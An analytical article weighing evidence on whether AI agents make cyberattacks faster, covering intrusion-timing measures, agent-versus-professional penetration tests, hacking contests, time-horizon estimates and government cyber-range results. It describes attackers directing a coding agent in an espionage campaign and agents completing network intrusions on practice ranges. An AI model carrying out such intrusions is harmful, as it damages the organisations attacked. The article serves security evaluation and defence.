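# Do AI agents make cyberattacks faster? The evidence on speed, persistence and round-the-clock operation

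## How the speed of an intrusion is measured

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the attacker does once inside. For decades people did this work by typing commands and running ready-made tools. Since at least 2025, some attackers have handed parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The operator is the person who sets the agent's goal and makes any decisions the agent does not.

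Security companies often describe attacks that use AI agents as running at "machine speed". Sam Rubin, head of Palo Alto Networks' threat-intelligence arm, Unit 42, told reporters at a briefing covered by CyberScoop that existing defences were not necessarily ready for "these machine-speed attacks". The phrase does not specify which part of an intrusion is fast. Observers can time any part, and a large gain in one may barely show in the timing of another. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats speed as a "tempo property" of an attack rather than one of its steps, and notes that researchers have neither a common measure of tempo nor a comparable human-paced baseline.

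### From reconnaissance to exfiltration

Suppose an attacker wants a company's customer records. Working from outside the network, the attacker first finds out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run (reconnaissance). The attacker then gets into one of them through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a deceptive message (initial access). This first machine rarely holds the records. It may be a web server that gives the attacker very little control, so the attacker looks around, collects any passwords stored in files, and tries to gain more powerful rights than the first account had (privilege escalation). The attacker uses those rights to move to other machines in the network (lateral movement) until one of them has the customer database, and then copies the data out of the network (exfiltration). Some attackers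 also encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed for months.

The attack chain is the series of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. It includes an entry for an espionage campaign of September 2025, in which the operators used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The entry lists techniques from the first scans to exfiltration.

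Much of an intrusion has to happen in order, however fast the attacker is, because some steps depend on others. An attacker can't use a password before finding it, or copy a database before reaching it. The word "chain" slightly oversimplifies the process, though, since attackers repeat the middle steps many times and some of their attempts fail.

### A script, a person and an agent

A script is a fixed list of commands. It can try a password on a thousand machines while a person is still typing the first attempt, but it cannot handle anything its author did not foresee. A person can read an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else, but this takes seconds or minutes each time, and people need sleep. An agent combines some of the script's speed with some of the person's flexibility. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in security, distinguishes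 agents, which revise their actions as results come in, from earlier automation, which mostly ran predefined workflows and relied on people to update its rules by hand.

Agents' ability to tailor an attack to each victim may matter as much as their speed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that tailoring used to be too expensive, so attackers relied on generic methods such as ransomware. It predicts that agents will make tailoring cheap.

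In real attacks, agents write and run scripts, and human operators step in. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of autonomy from level 0, a model that answers single requests, to level 4, a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. A criminal who uses a chatbot to draft a deceptive email is at level 1. No agent runs the resulting attack, though people may well call it "AI-powered".

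Speed alone does not show that an attacker used an AI agent. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another taking over. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to better organisation, with the first group now installing the second group's preferred tools during the original infection. This takes planning and a script but does not require AI.

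### Seven clocks on one attack

In an invented example, a software maker announces a flaw in its product and releases a patch on Monday 1 June. One firm that uses the product does not install the patch. On Thursday 4 June, investigators see the first attack that uses the flaw, against another company. At 22:00 on Wednesday 10 June, an attacker gets into the unpatched firm's web server. The attacker reaches a second machine at 22:40 and stops for the night at 23:30. The attacker returns at 20:00 the next day, finds the customer database, starts copying it out at 20:45 and leaves for good at 21:00. An employee notices the strange log-ins at 10:00 on Monday 15 June. The logs contain 300 commands, with a median gap of 12 seconds between commands.

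| Clock | Starts | Stops | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Public disclosure of the flaw | First known use in an attack on anyone | 3 days |
| Breakout time | First access | First lateral movement | 40 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration | First access | Theft of data | 22 hours 45 minutes |
| Elapsed time | Start of the attack | End of the attack, pauses included | 23 hours |
| Active time | Each time the attacker begins issuing commands | Each time the attacker stops | 2 hours 30 minutes in all |
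| Dwell time | First access | Detection | 4 days 12 hours |
| Command gap | One command | The next command | 12 seconds (median) |

All seven readings are correct. A journalist could write that the attack took forty minutes, or a day, or most of a week.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, favours breakout time and reports it every year. The measure matters to defenders because an intruder confined to one machine is much easier to remove. Some attacks have no breakout time, because an attacker who finds something worth stealing on the first machine may never move to a second. In one intrusion from CrowdStrike's 2025 data, exfiltration began within four minutes of first access (SecurityBrief US, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, 2026), while the average breakout took 29 minutes.

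Dwell time depends on the defenders at least as much as on the attacker. An alert security team can shorten it even if the attacker works no faster. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, although intruders had not become slower. Its investigators had handled many cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. The median in both groups was 122 days, because those intruders wanted to stay.

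Time to exploit describes a flaw rather than a single intrusion, and companies count it differently. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an average of minus seven days, meaning that attackers were, on average, using flaws a week before the repair came out. *Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026), another yearly review of incidents, gives a median of 322 days from the published repair or warning to exploitation. The two figures can both be right because Mandiant looks for the first use of a flaw by anyone, while Sophos looks for when a particular attacker used it on a particular victim, who had often left it unrepaired for most of a year. The date of first use is itself uncertain because, as Google Cloud warns in an earlier analysis, victims often do not publish it and investigators may not discover it.

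Sophos's figures also provide a real counterpart to the invented table and show why subtracting one published median from another is rarely safe. Across its 661 cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to make their first attempt on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in most company networks. The median time to exfiltration was about 79 hours, while the median dwell time was three days, or 72 hours. Together, these medians seem to imply that the typical intruder stole data seven hours after being detected. They cover different sets of attacks, because only attacks with a theft have a time to exfiltration, while every detected attack has a dwell time.

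### What "machine speed" runs together

"Machine speed" may mean that an agent spends less time on each step, which is a claim about the command gap. This is the easiest claim about speed to test because logs have timestamps, but it doesn't cover how many steps an intrusion takes or what happens between bursts of work.

Speed can also mean persistence, which includes both working without rest and continuing after repeated failures. An agent that works through the night shortens the elapsed time of an attack by removing a pause, but the active time stays the same. Continuing after forty failures affects whether the attack succeeds, and may make it longer because failed attempts take time. If a person would have given up, there is no human time to compare with the agent's.

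Activity at night is weak evidence that an attacker is using an AI agent, because human attackers already preferred the hours when nobody was watching. In Sophos' cases, attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, yet in that year's cases the company's responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video. An agent that could run without a break also doesn't necessarily do so. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that was active for a total of 140 minutes over two days.

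AI-assisted attackers can probe hundreds of targets at once and then concentrate on the weak ones, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Attacking many targets in parallel raises throughput, the number of attacks that an operator completes in a week, without shortening any single attack. Working in parallel inside one network can shorten an attack, but only partly, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Fifty agents can examine fifty machines in the time one agent needs for one, but they cannot use a password until one of them finds it.

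*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) uses a looser term, "attack compression", which it defines as a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs. By that definition, an agent can compress an attack without making it faster, for example by reducing the skill it requires.

### How far a faster step shortens the whole

A simple model makes the difference concrete. Let *N* be the number of steps that must follow one another, *d* the time the attacker takes to decide on each step, *x* the time each step takes to run, and *W* all the waiting. The elapsed time is then

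*T* = *N*(*d* + *x*) + *W*

The running time *x* depends mostly on the victim's machines and network. A search through a large disk takes as long for an agent as for a person. The waiting time *W* includes sleep, a delay until an administrator logs in, a deliberate pause until the office empties, and the time an operator takes to approve the next move. According to MITRE, the operators in the Claude Code campaign reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before exfiltration.

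In a hypothetical attack, a person works through 500 steps in sequence. Each step takes 25 seconds to decide on and 10 seconds to run, and the attack also includes 6 hours of waiting. The hands-on part takes 500 × 35 = 17,500 seconds, or about 4.9 hours, and the whole attack takes about 10.9 hours. If an agent makes each decision in 1 second instead, the hands-on part falls to 500 × 11 = 5,500 seconds, or about 1.5 hours, and the whole attack to about 7.5 hours. The agent decides 25 times faster than the person, which makes the hands-on part about 3.2 times faster and the whole attack only about 1.4 times faster.

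| Invented case | Hands-on time | Waiting | Whole attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 25 seconds per decision | 4.9 hours | 6 hours | 10.9 hours | 1 |
| Agent, 1 second per decision | 1.5 hours | 6 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.4 |
| Agent with instant decisions | 1.4 hours | 6 hours | 7.4 hours | 1.5 |
| Agent that needs twice as many steps | 3.1 hours | 6 hours | 9.1 hours | 1.2 |
| Agent that also removes the waiting | 1.5 hours | none | 1.5 hours | 7.1 |

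Cutting the decision time from one second to zero saves about eight minutes. Amdahl's law describes this pattern, in which the parts that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. An agent also loses time if it tries more things that fail. The agent in the example would be no faster than the person if it needed about 1,590 steps.

The last row of the table depends on what the person was doing during the six hours. If the person was asleep, the agent can work through those hours, and persistence contributes far more to the speed-up than quick decisions did. If the person was waiting for an administrator to log in, the agent has to wait too. The speed-up can therefore exceed 1.4, but nobody can tell which row describes a real attack without a record of its pauses.

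Running agents in parallel does not change the formula, so each victim still has 7.5 hours to notice the attack. But an operator who sets ten such agents on ten targets finishes all ten attacks in that time, while one person attacking them one after another would need about 109 hours.

If an attacker waits for each result before giving the next command, the command gap in a real log is *d* plus *x*. In the example, it would fall from 35 seconds to 11, which understates the speedup in deciding and overstates the speedup of the whole attack.

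### Reading a reported speed

A reported speed depends on when the clock started and stopped, and on which attacks were counted. The BusinessWorld headline *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* gets both wrong. The figure comes from Palo Alto Networks, which measures from when the attacker is already inside to confirmed data theft, so 72 minutes is not the time it takes to breach a system. The figure is also for the fastest quarter of intrusions, with or without AI, while the median was two days.

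A claim about speed also depends on the comparison, which might be with last year's attacks, an expert's estimate of how long the work would take a person, or people who were actually timed. Only the last two give a human baseline, and an estimate is much weaker evidence than a timing. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* does compare AI with people, at 1.4 seconds between inputs against 23.9. That ratio of about 17 applies to the gap between commands, but the headline applies it to the whole attack. Time horizons can be misread in a similar way. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how fast the model runs.

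Investigators working from a victim's systems seldom see the AI model, so they usually have to infer that one was involved. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that much of the activity takes place on the attackers' own systems, which it cannot see. In one case, Unit 42 inferred an agent's presence from several traces, including calls to AI models, structured notes passed between sessions, and scripts that its analysts judged to be machine-written. These traces do not depend on speed. An investigator who instead identifies an agent by how quickly it issues commands cannot also use that case as evidence that agents are fast.

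## The same work done by agents and by professionals

When someone claims that an agent "compressed" two weeks of work into a day, they are dividing a human's time by an agent's. The agent's time usually comes from timestamps, but the human's is often a guess, and any error in it carries over into the ratio. It is fairer to test people and agents on the same targets, as several groups have tried to do since 2025. Most used hacking competitions or penetration tests, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems and report the flaws they find.

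### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, is the comparison closest to a real intrusion. It tested ten security professionals and several agents on a university computer-science network of about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each professional received a student-level account, four days of access and a flat fee of $2,000, and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents that work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. Two versions ran for 16 hours each, one on GPT-5 and one on a mix of models from three companies. The researchers scored only the first ten hours, to match the professionals'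 limit.

| Tester | Running time | Reports | Valid | False or duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (average of ten) | up to 10 hours | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 10 hours scored | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 10 hours scored | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 17 minutes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | under 2 hours | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 1 |

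The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall in a ranking that weighted flaws by severity and technical difficulty. It made nine valid findings, three times as many as each of the two least productive professionals and about 70% as many as each of the two most productive. The agent was therefore three times as fast as a professional or somewhat slower, depending on which professional it is compared with.

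Findings per hour can also mislead when an agent stops early. Gray Swan, one of the organisations behind the study, reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped after 17 minutes. Its four valid findings in that time work out to about 14 an hour, roughly 20 times the professionals' average rate if they all used their full ten hours. But most of the flaws Codex reported were the kind an ordinary scanner finds, and it finished eleventh of fifteen.

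ARTEMIS, by contrast, did well because it was persistent and worked in parallel. It typically left longer gaps between reports than the people did, but Gray Swan reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting flaws after 8.5 hours, and that only one person got past eight hours. ARTEMIS also ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average, so it could follow up a lead without abandoning the scan that produced it. One professional noted a promising server and never went back to it. These gains would not show up in the gap between commands.

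The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version $59, against about $60 for an American penetration tester on an average salary. The agents' figures cover only model usage fees. They leave out the cost of the researcher who watched each run, the network staff who monitored for damage, and the work of weeding out false reports. Weeding out false reports could add a lot to the cost, since five of the GPT-5 version's 11 reports were false or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful log-in when the server had sent it back to the log-in page.

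A normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study is also limited as evidence on speed, because nobody had to reach a particular goal. It measured how much each tester found in a fixed time, not how long any of them would have needed to steal a given database. The models are now more than a year old.

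A larger comparison in 2026 was less favourable to agents. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that NetSPI and Synack ran 22 agent configurations against five web applications between May and August and compared the results with 425 assessments by 88 people in their training programme. The best model found 44% of the known issues, while entry-level testers averaged 49%. One agent that examined an application's source code produced 87 findings against 32 known issues, which left 55 for a person to check. Both companies sell testing by human experts, so they have an interest in this result, but the design is reasonable and two of the applications were not public, so no model could have memorised their flaws. The comparison measured coverage rather than time, so an agent that finds slightly less than a beginner might still be much faster.

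### Times from hacking competitions

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text, and the organiser's server records when they submit each one. The largest such comparison of teams with and without AI agents is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. It had 1,337 registered human-only teams and 156 that used AI agents under human supervision.

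*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams. But the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI-assisted team finished 32. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI-assisted ones were slightly slower on average, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. This may be because they also solved harder challenges, which take longer and for which many human-only teams recorded no time.

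Agents were also generally faster than humans in other contests, though by less than "machine speed" suggests. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an agent that reached 10,000 points 37.1% faster than the average of the top five human teams in a 2025 contest on industrial control systems.

After 13 hours one human team had overtaken the agent, and by hour 19 the agent was stuck at 17,100 points while human teams approached 19,000. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested agents on the fresh challenges of a live contest. The advanced agents beat most human teams in about a fifth of the cumulative running time, and the strongest would have placed second among the top ten, at a cost of $96.32 in model fees. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that in an earlier contest the AI teams were only about as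 fast as the best human teams, whose members said they had years of practice with the standard techniques.

*AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges about attacking AI systems, gives a far larger ratio, but it almost certainly compares the models' running time with all the time that passed before people finished, including when they were asleep or doing other things. One challenge took people 41.6 hours on average and models between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes, which would make the models at least 1,700 times faster. The same data give an average human time of 2,439.9 hours for another challenge, which would be more than 100 days of work around the clock.

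### How researchers fit a time horizon

Time-horizon studies also put human times next to agents' results, but for a different purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is

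*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at 10 hours and *b* at 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 2.5 hours and on 20% of those that take 40 hours.

This formula does not include the agent's running time. Suppose one agent has a time horizon of 10 hours but needs 15 hours for each attempt at a 10-hour task. Another has a horizon of 30 minutes and finishes a 30-minute task in one minute. The first agent's horizon is 20 times as long, but it works more slowly than a person, while the second works 30 times as fast as a person.

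Failed attempts reduce the speed-up. If an agent takes 4 hours per attempt at a task that takes a professional 10 hours, and succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, or 8 hours. This lowers the speed-up from 2.5 to 1.25, assuming that failures take as long as successes and that attempts are independent. Often they are not independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying the tasks it always failed would not help.

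METR says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. It doesn't publish exact running times because these vary with the company hosting the model and the agent's set-up.

### The latest time horizons

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made the first estimate for offensive security, putting the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes and its doubling time at about five months. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and reached about three hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. At a five-month doubling time, six minutes would have grown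 to only about 18 in the roughly eight months between the two sets of models. The rest of the increase must come from faster progress or from changes in the tasks, the agents' set-up and the human times used for comparison, but the headline figures don't show how much each contributed.

A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it is allowed to use. When the Lyptus researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Using more tokens normally takes longer, so a model can gain a longer time horizon by spending more time on each task.

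The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers the 80% point, which is closer to what an attacker could rely on. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat this trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so their horizons are very uncertain. Only six tasks in the set take people eight hours or more. Models have improved further since then, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten AISI's hardest practice network.

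METR's own figures are more recent but cover largely software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with about fourfold at the Lyptus rate. The difference may be due to the later date as much as to the type of task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

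### Timed people and estimated people

All these figures depend on knowing how long people take, and researchers know this best for short tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Long tasks are expensive to time, so they get the fewest measurements. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Partly for this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take literally its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The problem probably remains, because METR's November update added tasks with much longer estimated human times (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

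Even a measured time depends on who did the task. On one challenge in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took 3.0 hours on average, nearly five times as long as experts, who took 0.62. A novice working with an AI agent took seven hours, partly because the agent could not use one of the tools properly and the novice had to do that part by hand. The choice of average also matters, though less. METR uses the geometric mean, which is 2 hours for times of 1 hour and 4 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. METR (2026) puts the difference across its tasks at about 25%.

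METR thinks its human times are probably too long for professionals doing their normal jobs, because the people it hires are new to the project. This is less of a problem for intrusions, since an outside attacker doesn't know the victim's network either. Leaving out people who fail has the opposite effect and makes the average human time too short. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hard challenges that remained very difficult even for technical users with eight hours and a chatbot. An average of successful times excludes anyone who gives up after eight hours, even though that person would have needed longer and might never have succeeded.

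Estimating how long people would take adds further assumptions. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a procedure in which a language model estimates the human time for hacking challenges. The instructions specify an experienced person with standard security tools and supply reference points, such as five to ten hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains. The estimates therefore depend partly on reference points the researchers chose. Incident responders make a similar estimate in their heads when they judge how long a real attack would have taken people. They list what the attacker achieved and add up the days people would need to do it, but they rarely state who those people are.

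Unit 42 has put one intrusion at about two weeks of human work. To see how much such a phrase leaves open, take an invented agent that finishes an attack in 10 hours:

| What "two weeks" might mean | Human elapsed time | Agent's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen days on the calendar | 336 hours | 34 |
| One person, ten eight-hour days | 80 hours of work | 8 |
| One person whose ready-made tools halve that work | 40 hours of work | 4 |
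| Four people who split the 80 hours evenly | 20 hours of work | 2 |
| Four people with the same ready-made tools | 10 hours of work | 1 |

Four people can rarely split the work of an intrusion evenly, so the last two rows overstate the team's speed. But a criminal group with its own tools is a more realistic comparison for an agent than one person who writes everything from scratch.

Stealth is harder to account for. A careful intruder may wait days between steps to avoid attention, and a time estimate that includes those days is too long for an agent that makes no effort to hide. The head-to-head studies offer little evidence on this, because competitors in a capture-the-flag contest have no defenders to hide from, and the IT staff on the university network allowed the testers' suspicious activity to continue.

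## Practice networks and what longer running buys

Penetration tests and hacking contests show how many flaws an agent can find, but an attacker stealing data needs an unbroken route from the first machine to the data. Researchers test whether agents can complete such a route on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attacks and defences. A range has a fixed starting point and goal, and researchers can reset it after each run, so they can count how often an agent finishes, see how much further it gets with a larger budget, and sometimes time the whole attack.

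### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attacker starts with network access and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

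In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished twice as often. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that models an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, not on the industrial systems.

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a planted route through it, while Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, without human help.

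| Model | Results published | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
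| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | all completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. The agents started with a network connection but no account, and had to obtain the credentials of the research network's chief administrator. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models always succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast.

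The time also varied a lot between runs of the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median time was almost three times as long. Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run.

Showing that these times are a speed-up would require human times for the same networks. The Last Ones has a human estimate, 20 hours for an expert, but AISI plots the agents' progress in tokens, not hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, about 4.7 million tokens an hour, allows a rough conversion. At that pace, an agent would take a little over 6 hours to use 30 million tokens, the fewest with which any model has finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests, and about 21 hours to use the full budget of 100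 million. The agent would be somewhere between about as fast as the expert and three times as fast. Other models run at other speeds, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even in the slow case, an agent would finish the attack sooner than an expert because it works without breaks. An expert who starts at 9:00 on Monday and works eight-hour days finishes 20 hours of work at 13:00 on Wednesday, 52 hours later. An agent that starts at the same time and needs 21 hours finishes at 6:00 on Tuesday, in less than half the elapsed time.

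### Tests with tighter limits

AgentCyberRange, a public set of practice targets from Fudan University, gives agents much less time. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six pairings of a model with agent software in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. Each task had a two-hour timeout. Agents had up to 150 steps per task on web applications and up to 500 on eight company-style networks with 156 internal machines in total. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts.

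Its network runs lasted 85 minutes on average, while those of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, lasted 111. These averages include successes, failures and runs that hit the timeout, so they don't show how long a successful intrusion takes. GLM-5.1's average is so close to AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit that most of its runs must have ended near it. The same limit would have given a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a score of zero on the Zero Energy range, where its fastest run took more than five hours.

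Another test from June 2026 covered a shorter part of the attack chain. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes a trial of 19 models against 300 servers. Each server ran a vulnerable service alongside one secure service, or three in the harder version, and the agents had to work out which one was vulnerable. The weakest model succeeded 10.7% of the time and the strongest 69.3%. An agent could pass without moving to a second machine, stealing anything valuable or staying hidden, so the top score is not comparable with the 31.7% on AgentCyberRange. The test is better evidence about throughput than about the speed of one attack. Criminals who do not care which company they break into can accept a failure rate of 30% or much higher, provided each attempt is cheap.

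### What ten times the tokens buys

Persistence is fairly easy to measure on a practice network, because researchers can let an agent keep running and record when it succeeds. They usually measure the length of a run in tokens. The count includes everything the model reads, and an agent typically rereads its recent history before each action, so the total rises quickly. A model that reads 100,000 tokens before every action will reach 100 million tokens after only about 1,000 actions.

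AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security-testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, then

*S*(*B*) = *S*(*B*₀) + *g* log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

where *B*₀ is a starting budget and *g* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is an increase of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, so *g* is about 5.4 points, and ten times the tokens adds about 18 points. The next 18 points would need 500 million tokens. In AISI's actual results, about 8% of the tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

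The effect on time horizons is larger than you would expect from these percentages. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by the same proportion, ten times the tokens makes it about four and a half times as long. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes people 12 hours.

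AISI also compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve it. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. If an agent uses tokens at a steady rate, its speed advantage should stay the same or grow on longer tasks. But this is the best case, because the comparison uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task and ignores failed runs.

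Not every model can use the extra budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), tested five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, apparently because it could not do the harder steps at all. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing many steps.

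### One long run or several short ones

An operator can also spend the budget on fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, so two independent attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success. The results from AgentCyberRange show that the formula can be too optimistic. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the network tasks per attempt, so three independent attempts at equally hard tasks should have solved about 68% of them at least once. It actually solved 43.9%, because it failed many of the tasks on every attempt.

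Fresh attempts sometimes helped because the agent chose another approach. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5 used a ready-made tool against a server and failed. In another run, it wrote its own attack program and got in. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* reports large differences between runs for all six pairings. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) criticizes earlier research for mostly examining whether a model can succeed and seldom whether it does so reliably.

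Restarting is also easier on a range than in a real intrusion, because researchers restore the network before each attempt. A real victim's network keeps the locked accounts, crashed services and log entries from the previous attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist. An intrusion is clearly the second kind of task, so several attempts on one victim are worth less than the formula implies. An operator who moves on to a different victim does get a clean start.

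### Loops, stalls and lost notes

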